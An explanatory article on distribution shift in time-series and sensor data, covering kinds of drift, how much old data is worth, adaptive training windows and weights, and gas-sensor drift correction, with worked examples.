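# Distribution Shift over Time in Sensor and Time-Series Data, and Why Old Training Data Can Lose Value

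## What does it mean for the distribution of a time series to change?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as the hourly temperature outside an office block or the daily price of a share. Machine learning uses time series to forecast later values from earlier ones, and to estimate quantities that are hard to measure from ones that are easy to measure. In both cases, a model is trained on past data and then run on later data.

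Standard methods assume that training data and later data come from the same probability distribution, meaning that each value, and each combination of values, occurs about as often in both. Over months and years this assumption tends to fail because sensors age, owners insulate their buildings, and customers change their habits. Distribution shift over time is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is later used on. It can make ten years of careful records less useful for training than their length suggests.

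Most of the definitions below use the example of an office building whose manager wants to predict its electricity demand from a temperature sensor on the roof.

### Windows, horizons and stationarity

A forecaster first cuts a series into training examples. Each example pairs a lookback window X, the recent values that the model reads, with a horizon Y, the values that it must predict. With a window of two values and a horizon of one, the series 20, 21, 19, 20, 20, 19, 21, 20 gives six pairs, starting with (20, 21) → 19 and (21, 19) → 20. Real windows are longer. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained networks to map 168 past values to the next 24, which for hourly data means using a week to predict a day. X can also hold other inputs, such as a temperature reading. Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions as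 close as possible to the true horizons, on average over all the pairs.

A series is stationary when its statistical properties do not change over time. The usual ones to check are the mean, the variance (how widely values spread around the mean) and the autocorrelation (how strongly a value depends on the values some fixed number of steps before it). The eight values above look stationary: the first four and the last four both have a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.5. Now add 4 to each of the last four, which gives 20, 21, 19, 20, 24, 23, 25, 24. The variance within each half is still 0.5, but the mean has moved from 20 to 24, and the series is no longer stationary. A model that learned from the first half has only met inputs between 19 and 21. In the second half every input lies between 23 and 25. (Eight numbers cannot settle the question, of course. Stationarity belongs to the process behind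 the data, and a short sample can at most look consistent with it.)

Seasonal data are strictly non-stationary too, since the expected temperature in July differs from the one in January, but practitioners don't always apply the definition so strictly. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) excludes three popular benchmarks of traffic, electricity and weather from its tests because their strong periodic signals make them nearly stationary in practice. A repeating change does little harm if the training pairs cover the whole cycle. A change does harm when the new data fall outside what the old pairs cover, or when the old pairs no longer reflect how inputs relate to outputs.

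### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Each pair (X, Y) is a draw from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which one can factor in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) describes how often each target occurs. P(Y|X) describes which targets go with a given input, and a predictive model is trained to learn this relationship.

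In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Electricity demand typically follows a U-shaped curve in temperature, with heating at the cold end and cooling at the warm end. The strength of this relationship varies by place. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026), a quadratic curve in temperature explains 71% of the variance of daily load in one zone of a load dataset and 1% in another. Suppose the office building's demand in kilowatts is 40 + 0.2(T − 18)², where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. Demand is then 120 at −2 °C and 60 at both 8 °C and 28 °C. If the manager has only winter data and draws a straight line through the points at −2 °C and 8 °C, the line falls by 6 kilowatts per degree and works tolerably until spring. On a July day at 28 °C, it predicts −60 kilowatts when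 the actual demand is 60.

The building in that example used 60 kilowatts at 28 °C all along, so a model with the right curve would still have been accurate in the summer. Storkey (2008) explains in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that how often an input occurs does not affect the right prediction for it. Covariate shift does damage in practice because real models are approximations that are accurate only where they had training data.

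In label shift, by contrast, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this prior probability shift and reserve the term for problems where the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The office example does not strictly qualify, because temperature causes demand, but the same change in probabilities can still occur there. Suppose the manager only wants a warning of peak hours, which make up 5% of all hours, and the archive contains every peak hour and an equal number of ordinary ones. Suppose also that freezing readings occur in 40% of peak hours and 5% of ordinary hours. The probability that a freezing reading signals a peak is then 0.89 in the balanced archive but 0.30 in the real stream. A model that has learned the archive correctly will therefore give far too many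 warnings. Because the cause is known, one can correct the output by reweighting it with the true proportions of peak and ordinary hours.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). After the owner insulates the walls, for example, the building needs 50 kilowatts at 8 °C instead of 60. Old pairs then give the wrong power for a given temperature, no matter how many of them there are.

The kind of shift an event produces depends partly on the model's inputs. Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Change*, simulated family houses whose occupants changed, and counted the change as concept drift because occupancy was not among the model's inputs. Had occupancy been an input, the same event would have been mostly covariate shift, an unusual input with a known effect. The same applies to seasons. *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction* (2025) gives temperature a different coefficient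 for each month, since demand responds more sharply to it in summer and winter. If the month is an input, the model has one fixed relation to learn; otherwise, the relation appears to change through the year.

Pure kinds of shift are probably the exception in data recorded over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) were rarer than the pure kinds, and too hard to solve. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, say instead that the kinds rarely occur alone. The later view looks right for sensor data because, for example, the weather keeps changing while a building's walls are being insulated.

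### Instruments, the world and the records

Shifts of the same type can have different causes. A change in the instrument is easy to overlook. Suppose the roof sensor, after some years in the sun, reads two degrees too high. A reading of 8 °C now means the true temperature is 6 °C, and demand at that reading is 68.8 kilowatts instead of 60. Storkey calls this domain shift. The relation between true temperature and demand is the same as before, but the model receives only the reading, and the relation between the reading and demand has changed.

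The distribution can also change because the world being measured changes. A building's electricity load, for example, shifts when winters turn milder, tenants move out, or someone puts solar panels on the roof. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) compares models retrained every month with a model trained once a year, because new appliances and new consumption patterns keep changing the load.

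Finally, the records can change while the sensor and the building stay the same. A software update might switch the log from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or from spot readings to hourly averages. A cleaning script might delete values that look implausible. Storkey notes that sensors may well fail more often in the conditions that produce extreme measurements, in which case an archive will have too few readings from the coldest hours. The balanced archive of peak hours is another example.

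The right response to a change in distribution depends on its cause, which may not be identifiable from the data. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, argue that changes with different origins can look alike in P(X, Y) yet call for different responses. If demand at a reading of 8 °C rises from 60 to 68.8 kilowatts, the sensor may be off by two degrees, or new tenants may like warm rooms. In the first case, the manager can subtract two degrees from new readings and the whole archive is usable again. In the second, the archive is out of date. A second thermometer would distinguish the two cases faster than more data from the first.

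### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a change by its start point, its end point, and the width between them. A sudden change has a width of zero, as when a technician replaces the roof sensor overnight. In a gradual change, old and new conditions coexist for a while and the new ones slowly take over. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of engineers alternating between a faulty sensor node and its replacement while they test the new one. Many authors use "incremental" for a single condition that moves steadily from one state to another, as an ageing sensor does. From here on, "gradual" covers both.

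Recurring change deserves its own category because it brings old conditions back. Two measures from Webb and colleagues illustrate this. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length is the total distance the distribution moves in between. In seasonal data, the path from one January to the next is long, but the magnitude is close to zero if nothing else has changed. Last January's records may therefore be a better guide to this January than last October's, so age in days is a poor measure of how stale data are.

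Sources disagree on whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change, so it treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. The disagreement has little substance, since both sides would want the model to take the date as an input.

### The quarrel over names

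Inconsistent use of the term "concept drift" also causes confusion. Many authors use it for any change in P(X, Y). Gama et al. (2013) do so in a footnote to their survey, where they call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift but count the other kinds as concept drift too. Others use the term only for changes in P(Y|X). Zhao and colleagues contrast it with "temporal shift", which they define as a change in the marginal distributions while the conditional distributions stay the same.

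| Source | Any change in P(X, Y) | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) does not | P(Y\|X) changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | dataset shift | covariate shift | concept shift |
| Webb and colleagues | concept drift | pure covariate drift | class drift |
| Barboza and colleagues | concept drift | covariate shift, virtual drift | distributional shift, real drift |
| Zhao and colleagues | distribution shift | temporal shift | concept drift |
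| Holzinger and Colletti | temporal distribution shift | covariate shift | concept drift |

Some names are used for both kinds of change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list "population drift" as a synonym for covariate shift, while *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it as a synonym for a change in P(Y|X).

Zhao and colleagues also claim that concept drift involves several correlated series and is not inherent in a single one. This follows from their definition of concept drift as a change in the relationship between a target series and outside inputs. If X is whatever the model takes as input, a single series can also have concept drift. For example, the values (20, 21) could be followed by 19 one year and by 22 the next. Berthelier and colleagues show this in data from one electricity customer, where similar lookback windows precede different horizons.

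Here, distribution shift over time means any change in P(X, Y), and covariate shift means a change in P(X) alone. Concept drift means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, unless P(X|Y) stays fixed, in which case the change is called label shift. Sensor drift is a change in an instrument's response to the same physical quantity, so it is a cause of distribution shift rather than a type of it.

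### What it means to transfer from old data

Here, the archive is the data from earlier conditions, and fresh data comes from the conditions the model now faces. Transfer means using what a model learned from the archive on fresh data. The simplest way is to freeze the model, which means training it on the archive and running it unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training the old model on fresh data, so the archive affects the new model only through the old model's parameters. Pooling puts old and fresh examples into one training set. These methods can be combined, for example by fine-tuning a model on pooled data.

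Raisch and colleagues ran all of these side by side on eight simulated houses over five years. The task was to predict the indoor temperature over the next hour. Most of their models started from a network that had already trained on 450 other simulated houses. With no retrofit and no change of occupants, the average error in the fifth year came out as follows:

- 0.110 °C for a model that trained on one month of the house's own data and then stayed frozen
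- 0.084 °C for a model that continued training each month on the newest month alone
- 0.071 °C for a model that went back to the 450-house network each month and trained on everything the house had recorded so far

A pooled model that started from random parameters instead only got its error down to 0.103 °C, and its first-year error was 0.575 °C, so starting from the older network helped a lot while the house had little data of its own. Pooling did best in this comparison, but the conditions favoured it because the house's physics were the same in year one and year five. When the researchers insulated the houses in the third year, the pooled model did better, mainly in winter, once they discarded all data from before the insulation.

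## Why can adding old data make a model worse?

Raisch and colleagues' pooled model improved when they discarded the data from before the insulation, even though this left it fewer examples. More data usually helps because every reading has some random error, and these errors cancel when a model averages over many readings. Old readings help in this way too, but if conditions have changed, they also pull the model towards the old conditions, and averaging does not remove this pull. Statisticians call the random error "variance" and the systematic pull "bias". One can calculate both exactly in the simple case of estimating a mean.

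### What an archive is worth in fresh readings

Suppose new tenants have moved into the office building, and the manager wants to know its mean overnight demand now. The manager has n fresh readings from after the move and an archive of m readings from before it. Each reading is the true mean at the time plus independent noise of variance s², and the old mean differs from the new one by an offset D. Let F be the average of the fresh readings and A the average of the archive. The manager can mix them as (1 − w)F + wA, where w is the weight on the archive. The expected squared error of the mixture is its variance plus its squared bias:

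error(w) = (1 − w)² · s²/n + w² · (s²/m + D²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight and its error:

w = k/(n + k) and error = s²/(n + k), where k = 1/(1/m + D²/s²)

An average of n + k fresh readings would have the same error, so adding the archive helps as much as adding k fresh readings. If D is zero, k equals m, and each old reading helps as much as a fresh one. Otherwise, k never exceeds s²/D², however long the archive is.

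Take s = 1, D = 0.2 and m = 10,000. The archive is then worth about 25 fresh readings, and extending it to a million readings would add less than one tenth of a reading to that. The mean squared errors are:

| Fresh readings | Discard the archive | Pool everything equally | Best weight on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.029 (w = 0.71) |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.008 (w = 0.20) |

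Pooling has almost the same error in both rows, close to D² = 0.04, because the archived readings dominate the average. That is lower than the error from averaging 10 fresh readings alone, but about four times the error from averaging 100.

Pooling all the data is better than discarding the archive when D² is less than s²(1/n + 1/m). The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between A and F, so pooling does harm when the offset exceeds one standard error. A conventional test requires a difference of about two standard errors. With 100 fresh readings the offset is two standard errors, so the test would miss it about half the time, even though pooling quadruples the error. The best weight is also hard to find, because it depends on D, which the manager can only estimate from the same noisy readings.

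The manager could also pool only part of the archive. With 100 fresh readings, adding 14 old ones lowers the error from 0.0100 to 0.0094. The gain is gone by 33 old readings, and the error keeps rising as more are added. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports the same pattern in a simple linear classifier and in image recognition tasks. Adding a few examples from a shifted distribution lowered the error on the target task, but adding many raised it.

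Clinical trials have a similar problem when they reuse control patients from earlier trials. *Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* calculates how many new patients the earlier ones are equivalent to by comparing the variance of an estimate with and without differences between trials. By the same calculation, the archive here is equivalent to 25 new data points.

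These formulas assume independent noise, but the noise in sensor readings is rarely independent. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.9 and decays geometrically with the time between readings, 100 consecutive readings estimate the mean only about as well as 6 independent ones, so counting rows overestimates how much fresh data there is. Discarding the archive then gives an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for pooling, so the archive now reduces the error instead of increasing it.

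In classification, the damage can be abrupt. Suppose that at some temperature the probability that the next hour is a peak hour is now 0.60, but was 0.45 in the archive. The correct label is now "peak", but a pooled sample gives the wrong label once more than two thirds of it is old, because at two thirds the pooled probability is 0.60/3 + 0.45 · 2/3 = 0.50. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) analyses the case where every old probability is on the other side of 0.50 from the new one and half as far from it. Pooling then flips every label once the archive is more than twice the size of the fresh sample. With a smaller archive the labels stay right, but the pooled probabilities are closer to 0.50, so the learner needs more data to find the correct labels.

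### Steady drift and the best window

A change of tenants happens once. An ageing sensor or a growing number of appliances moves the mean a little at every step. Suppose the mean moves by d per reading, and the manager estimates its current value by averaging the last r readings. The newest reading is up to date, the one before is out by d, and the oldest is out by (r − 1)d. On average the window is out by d(r − 1)/2, so the expected squared error is

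error(r) = s²/r + d²(r − 1)²/4

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, this gives:

| Window r | Noise term | Drift term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 24.950 | 24.951 |

The best window is about 27 readings. For slow drift, its length is close to (2s²/d²)^(1/3), so drift that is eight times slower makes the best window four times longer. In the table, a window about a third of the best length doubles the error, while one about four times the best length nearly quintuples it.

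Having ten thousand readings instead of a hundred does not change the best window or its error. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, contrasts this with data from a fixed distribution, where the error goes to zero as the sample grows. This minimum error applies to averages, though. If the manager knows that the drift follows a straight line, fitting a line removes the bias but makes the variance about four times as large, and a window of 100 readings then has an error of 0.039. This works only while the drift continues to follow that line.

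### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

A learning algorithm usually chooses among many candidate models, so a bound on its error must cover all of them at once. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) compare each candidate's average error under two distributions and define the distance between the distributions as the largest difference for any candidate. If this distance is small, ranking the candidates on old data gives almost the same result as ranking them on current data, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

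For a window of the last r observations, the error in judging the candidates is then at most the sum of two parts:

statistical error + drift error ≤ C/√r + (largest distance between the current distribution and any in the window)

The constant C grows with the variety of the candidates. For classifiers with two classes, it is proportional to √ν, where ν is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step, the bound becomes roughly √(ν/r) + rΔ. The best window is then proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so it depends on the speed of drift in the same way as the window for a mean. Multiplying the VC dimension by eight doubles the best window.

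Earlier methods needed a value for Δ in advance, which is rarely available. Mazzetto and Upfal choose the window from the data alone:

1. Pick an acceptable probability of failure, such as 5%, and compute S(r), a limit on the statistical error of a window of r observations. S(r) shrinks roughly as 1/√r.
2. Start with the newest observation alone, so r = 1.
3. Measure the distance between the last r observations and the last 2r.
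4. If the distance is at most 4 · S(r), double r and return to step 3.
5. If the distance is larger, or if there are fewer than 2r observations, stop and train on the last r.

The algorithm works without estimating the drift. A small distance in step 3 means that the extra observations reduce noise by more than they add drift, so doubling the window cannot worsen the guarantee. A distance above the limit is too large to come from noise alone, so some distribution among the last 2r must differ from the current one by more than S(r), and every longer window would include it. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the bound gives for the best window. For classification, Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

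For two-class problems, step 3 needs only an ordinary training run, which fits a classifier to all 2r observations after the labels of the newer half are flipped. A good fit means that some candidate predicts the original labels well on the older half and badly on the newer half, so the two halves differ.

The constants matter in practice. In the steady drift above, the averages of the last r and the last 2r readings differ by about dr/2. Even with S(r) as low as 1/√r, the algorithm passes the test at r = 64, where the difference is 0.32 and the limit is 0.50, and stops at r = 128, where the difference is 0.64 and the limit is 0.35. The typical error is then 0.64, compared with 0.23 for a window of 27. The full formula gives a larger S(r), which would make the window longer. The theorem describes how the error scales, and anyone using the rule on a real sensor would want to tune the threshold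 on past data.

The proof also assumes independent observations, and exact training is infeasible for many model classes. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives an older rule, which uses the longest recent window that some candidate model still fits with few mistakes. The rule assumes that some candidate is exactly right at each moment, which is rarely true of noisy sensor data. Another weakness, the use of one worst-case formula for the statistical error, was later removed by Mazzetto. For discrete data, such as which products an online shop sells each day, the 2024 algorithm estimates that error from the observations. If a few products make up most of the sales, the algorithm needs fewer observations and can use a shorter window.

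Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, set the threshold from the data instead. They estimate quantities such as value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small, given probability of exceeding. They accept a long window if its estimate fits every shorter recent window almost as well as that window's own estimate does. To set the allowed gap, they resample the shorter window many times, refit on each resample, and measure how much worse the fit gets by chance. For correlated data, they resample blocks of consecutive observations. In simulations with breaks, smooth change and shifting volatility, the method had lower losses than fixed windows or the full history, though it was not the best in every scenario.

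*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) studies forecasts made from a few factors extracted from many series. In its simulations, a rolling window chosen from the data was nearly as accurate as the full sample when the relation used for forecasting was stable. When that relation broke or changed smoothly, the window reduced relative error by at least 0.28 compared with the full sample.

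### Weights instead of a window

A window gives full weight to the readings inside it and none to those outside. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out how much weight each past period should have. In their model, every period's distribution is a random distortion of a common parent distribution: some regions of the data become more likely and others less, with no overall direction. If period j back has weight βj and nj observations, the expected extra error on the next period is proportional to

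mismatch(β) + c · Σ βj²/nj

The mismatch is the expected squared difference between the next period's distortion and the weighted mix of past distortions. The other term is sampling noise, and the constant c sets how much it matters relative to the shifts. Earlier theory mostly gave upper limits on the error, whereas this formula gives the expected error itself in the limit of large samples.

Three common ways of weighting past data are optimal under different conditions. If sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all the data equally. If the shifts dominate and each period's distortion depends only on the one before, the newest period gets most of the weight and all periods share the rest equally. With a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive distortions and 50 past periods, the newest gets 0.804 and each of the others 0.004. If the distortions also have a short-lived random component,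 the weights decay exponentially with age, plus a small equal share for every period.

That equal share exists because the distortions fluctuate around a fixed parent distribution. Even very old data help to locate the parent, and the best prediction of the next period lies between the newest period and the parent. An ageing sensor's readings don't fluctuate around a fixed distribution, so the oldest ones keep getting less useful. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid of systematic and random shift may describe real data better.

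They tested the weights on daily volatility forecasts for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012. Their method beat both equal pooling and a window of the last ten weeks, and was statistically indistinguishable from exponential weighting. The estimated weights also looked much like exponential ones. The result explains why exponential weighting, a popular rule of thumb, works, but it gives forecasters who already use it little reason to switch.

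### Why data from before a break can still help

Economists call an abrupt change in a relation a structural break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the usual advice to use only the data after the break need not give the best forecasts, for the same reason that the old tenants' readings helped when there were only ten new ones. In a linear regression, the sample should include more old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise increased at the break. For a plain mean with constant noise, the best share of old readings in an equally weighted sample is s²/(2nD²). With D = 0.2 and 100 fresh readings, the best share is 12.5%, or about 14 old readings, as above. With 10 fresh readings, the formula gives more than 100%, which means using the whole archive.

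In models that predict a series from its own past, the best training window also depends on whether a break made the series more or less persistent, according to the companion paper *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*.

These results assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann tested forecasts made without that knowledge, using simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and on a second series. The table gives each method's squared forecast error, relative to that of a model trained on all the data, for series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. One method estimates the date of the break and trains only on later data. The other averages forecasts from models trained on windows of many lengths, without estimating the date.

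| What changes at the break | Only data after the estimated break | Average over many windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Effect of the second series rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Effect of the second series rises from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Only the noise changes, from a standard deviation of 1 to 4 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

The date of the large break was easy to find, and training on all the data gave two and a half times the error of training on only the later data. For the small break, averaging over windows did better because it didn't depend on a poorly estimated date. In the last row, the relation didn't change and the old data were cleaner, so discarding them raised the error by 21%.

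The results support the theory less well in one respect. A method that used the estimated size and date of the break to calculate how much old data to keep usually did slightly worse than keeping none. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) points to the underlying difficulty, which is that soon after a break there is too little new data to measure its size. Old data is also most valuable during this period.

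According to the same work, the ideal weights decay roughly exponentially with age if the relation changes often and by small amounts. If it jumps between two regimes, all observations within a regime get the same weight, but the weight differs between regimes. In the tenant example with 100 fresh readings, each fresh reading gets about 400 times the weight of an old one, whether the old one dates from the week before the move or from ten years earlier.

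### When only the inputs have changed

Under pure covariate shift, unlike in the cases so far, old data do not give wrong information about the quantity of interest. The office building's demand, for example, follows the same curve in winter and summer. If the manager fits a quadratic curve to winter data, the estimate is right on average at every temperature, including those in July.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this for well-specified models, meaning models that can represent the true relation. For a large class of these, ordinary training on the old data alone, with no correction for the shift, has a worst-case error within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve.

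The drawback is that the fitted curve is noisier. Suppose the manager has 1,000 readings spread evenly between −2 °C and 8 °C, each with random error of standard deviation 5 kilowatts. The fitted curve is then typically off by about 0.3 kilowatts within that range and by about 13 kilowatts at 28 °C. Unlike the offset D, this error shrinks toward zero as readings are added, and four times as many winter readings would halve it. A single week of warm-weather readings would reduce it with far less data.

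A straight line cannot represent the true curve, so more winter data only makes the fit settle more firmly on the wrong slope. A common remedy is to weight each old example by the ratio of how often its input occurs now to how often it occurred in the archive. The line then fits best where current inputs are most common. Ge and colleagues show that this weighting is the best available method in some cases where the model is misspecified, provided the ratios are bounded. It cannot help with July if the archive has no warm days to weight.

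They also argue that well-specified models are becoming the normal case, because large networks can represent almost any relation. But this ability doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. The manager's quadratic curve works in July because it has only three parameters, and winter data is enough to determine all of them. A large network can represent the right curve, but also many others that match it in winter and differ in summer, and the archive doesn't contain the data needed to distinguish them.

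### When old conditions return

Using a window of recent data assumes that newer data are more relevant, which fails for seasonal data. Suppose daily temperatures vary around their monthly mean with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the manager wants to estimate this January's mean. Last January's mean differed from it by 1 °C, and October's by 8 °C. If the days are treated as independent, the formula for the worth of an archive shows that the 31 readings from last January are worth about 7 fresh readings. The 31 readings from October are nine months newer, but together they are worth about a seventh of a fresh reading.

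An algorithm that lengthens its window backwards from the present reaches October first, stops there, and never gets to last January. Mazzetto and Upfal's method can handle small changes that keep reversing, because its bound depends on how far past distributions are from the current one, not on the total change in between. In their example, the correct labels of two small groups of inputs flip back and forth at every step. The flips add up to a large drift, but no past distribution is ever far from the current one, so the algorithm can use the whole history. Seasonal swings are too large for this to work, and the usual remedy is to include the date among the inputs or to select past periods that resemble the present.

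Pesaran and Timmermann note that early data can be more useful than recent data when a structural break reverses and the old relation returns. Short estimation windows can also leave out rare events. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* observes that during the financial crisis, forecasters who used short windows had no earlier turbulence in their samples.

Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, compared ways of choosing past training data for a model that ranks US shares by their returns over the next few minutes or hours. For forecasts 5 minutes ahead, six months of data drawn mostly from the recent part of the past year gave better rankings than the latest six months. For forecasts one or two hours ahead, the best samples were 12 or 24 months of data drawn evenly from the past two or three years. The differences were small, and Chalvatzis identified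 the best samples only after seeing the test results, so the results don't establish how far back to go.

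## What happens when the sensor itself changes?

The error in the office building's roof sensor was easy to remove because it was one known offset in one reading. Gas sensors and electrodes implanted in the brain are harder to correct because they come in arrays whose channels change at different rates, and outside the laboratory there is usually no second instrument that shows the true value.

### How a metal-oxide gas sensor drifts

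A metal-oxide gas sensor is a film of metal oxide, such as tin dioxide, on a small heater. Oxygen from the air sticks to the hot surface and traps electrons, which raises the film's electrical resistance. A gas such as ethanol reacts with that oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance falls. The instrument records the resistance in clean air (the baseline) and the change when the gas arrives.

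Each film responds to many gases, so a little ethanol and a lot of acetone can produce the same reading on a single sensor. An electronic nose therefore combines several sensors with different sensitivities, and a classifier identifies the gas from the pattern of their responses.

In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) attribute most drift to chemical and physical changes at the sensor. The sensor ages as the surface of its metal oxide film slowly reorganises, and it is poisoned when gases from earlier measurements or other contaminants bind to the film and come off slowly or not at all. Humidity, temperature and pressure also affect the sensor's response.

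Drift is most harmful when it changes the sensors' responses relative to one another. Suppose ethanol raises sensor A's reading twice as much as sensor B's, while acetone raises both equally. If ageing halves sensor A's sensitivity, ethanol now raises both equally, and the classifier reports acetone. This is concept drift for the classifier, even though the gases' chemistry has not changed.

### Three years of gas measurements

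The standard test of drift correction is a dataset that Vergara and colleagues published in 2012. Sixteen metal-oxide sensors at the University of California San Diego measured six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) over 36 months. Each of the 13,910 measurements consists of 128 numbers, eight per sensor, which describe the size of the resistance change and how fast it rises and falls. The measurements are split chronologically into ten batches of uneven size. Batch 1 has 445 measurements from the first two months, the first five batches together have 3,633 from the first 16 months, and batch 10 has 3,600 from month 36.

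Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, trained classifiers on batch 1 and tested them on every later batch, to mimic an instrument that is calibrated once and then installed. They first rescaled each of the 128 numbers so that its values in batch 1 ran from 0 to 1. With the same scaling, the values in batch 2 ran from −57.8 to 2,624. Accuracy dropped substantially over time. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, did better than support vector machines or boosted decision trees.

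In a more recent test, reported in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025), Schaller, Kruse and colleagues trained classifiers on batches 1 to 5, which cover more than a year, and tested them on batches 6 to 10. They compared this with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides all the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The scores are F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

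| Classifier | Random split of all batches | Train on batches 1–5, test on 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble from the 2012 work | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Automated model search | 0.99 | 0.76 |

A random split gives the classifier labelled examples from every period, including the test periods. The high scores in the middle column show that a single classifier can cover all 36 months if it has labels from all of them, so the aged sensors still provided enough information to identify the gas. The classifiers in the right-hand column failed because the early batches they were trained on had no examples of the later patterns.

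The best result in that column came from software that searches over many models and settings. It selected an ensemble made up mostly of random forests (averages of many decision trees), which scored 16 points higher than the next best model, a convolutional network with 0.60. The ensemble's score was still about a quarter lower than on the random split.

### Recalibration and ensembles

The oldest remedy is to recalibrate by exposing the sensors to a known concentration of a reference gas at the start and again at regular intervals. If a sensor's resistance first changed by 50 kilohms and now changes by 40, the software multiplies its later readings by 1.25. Component correction is a refinement for sensor arrays. The software finds the main direction in which the array's response to the reference gas moves over time, then removes the part of every reading that lies along that direction.

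Both versions assume that the other gases drift as the reference gas does. A contaminant that blocks the reaction with ammonia more than the one with toluene would violate this assumption. Component correction also assumes that drift keeps moving in the same direction, and Schaller and colleagues note that it can underperform when drift is erratic or nonlinear. Calibrating with labelled samples requires someone to bring known gases to every sensor. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, say that practitioners often calibrate this way because it restores performance reliably, but that it severely constrains real deployments.

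Vergara and colleagues proposed an ensemble of classifiers instead. Whenever a new labelled batch arrives, the operator trains a new classifier on it and keeps the old ones. Each classifier's vote is weighted by its accuracy on the newest labelled batch, and the ensemble predicts the gas with the largest weighted vote. Old classifiers lose influence as their accuracy falls and regain it if old conditions return. They can lose it slowly, though. If weights are proportional to accuracy, two old classifiers with accuracies of 50% and 60% outvote a new one with 90% accuracy when they agree with each other.

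The score of 0.29 in the table is a poor measure of how well this method works as designed. The method depends on a recent labelled batch, but Schaller and colleagues supplied no labels after month 16, and they ran the ensemble with simple "hard" voting. Their result does show that an ensemble of old classifiers is no substitute for new labels.

### Aligning drifted with undrifted readings

Alignment transforms the drifted readings, or the features computed from them, until their distribution matches that of the original batch, and then applies the original classifier. It requires new readings but not new labels. This is a form of domain adaptation, which uses data from the target conditions to adapt a model trained under other conditions.

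The simplest version subtracts each batch's average from its data. Zheng and Paiva found that this kept accuracy between 70% and 75% until batch 6, about 18 months after calibration. It was the most accurate method on batches 4 to 7 but did much worse afterwards. They also tried two published methods that project the data to make the batch averages coincide. Both beat the uncorrected classifier, most clearly on batches 5 to 7. But the results depended heavily on a few tuning parameters, and they chose the values that gave the best average accuracy on the labelled test batches, which an operator could not do.

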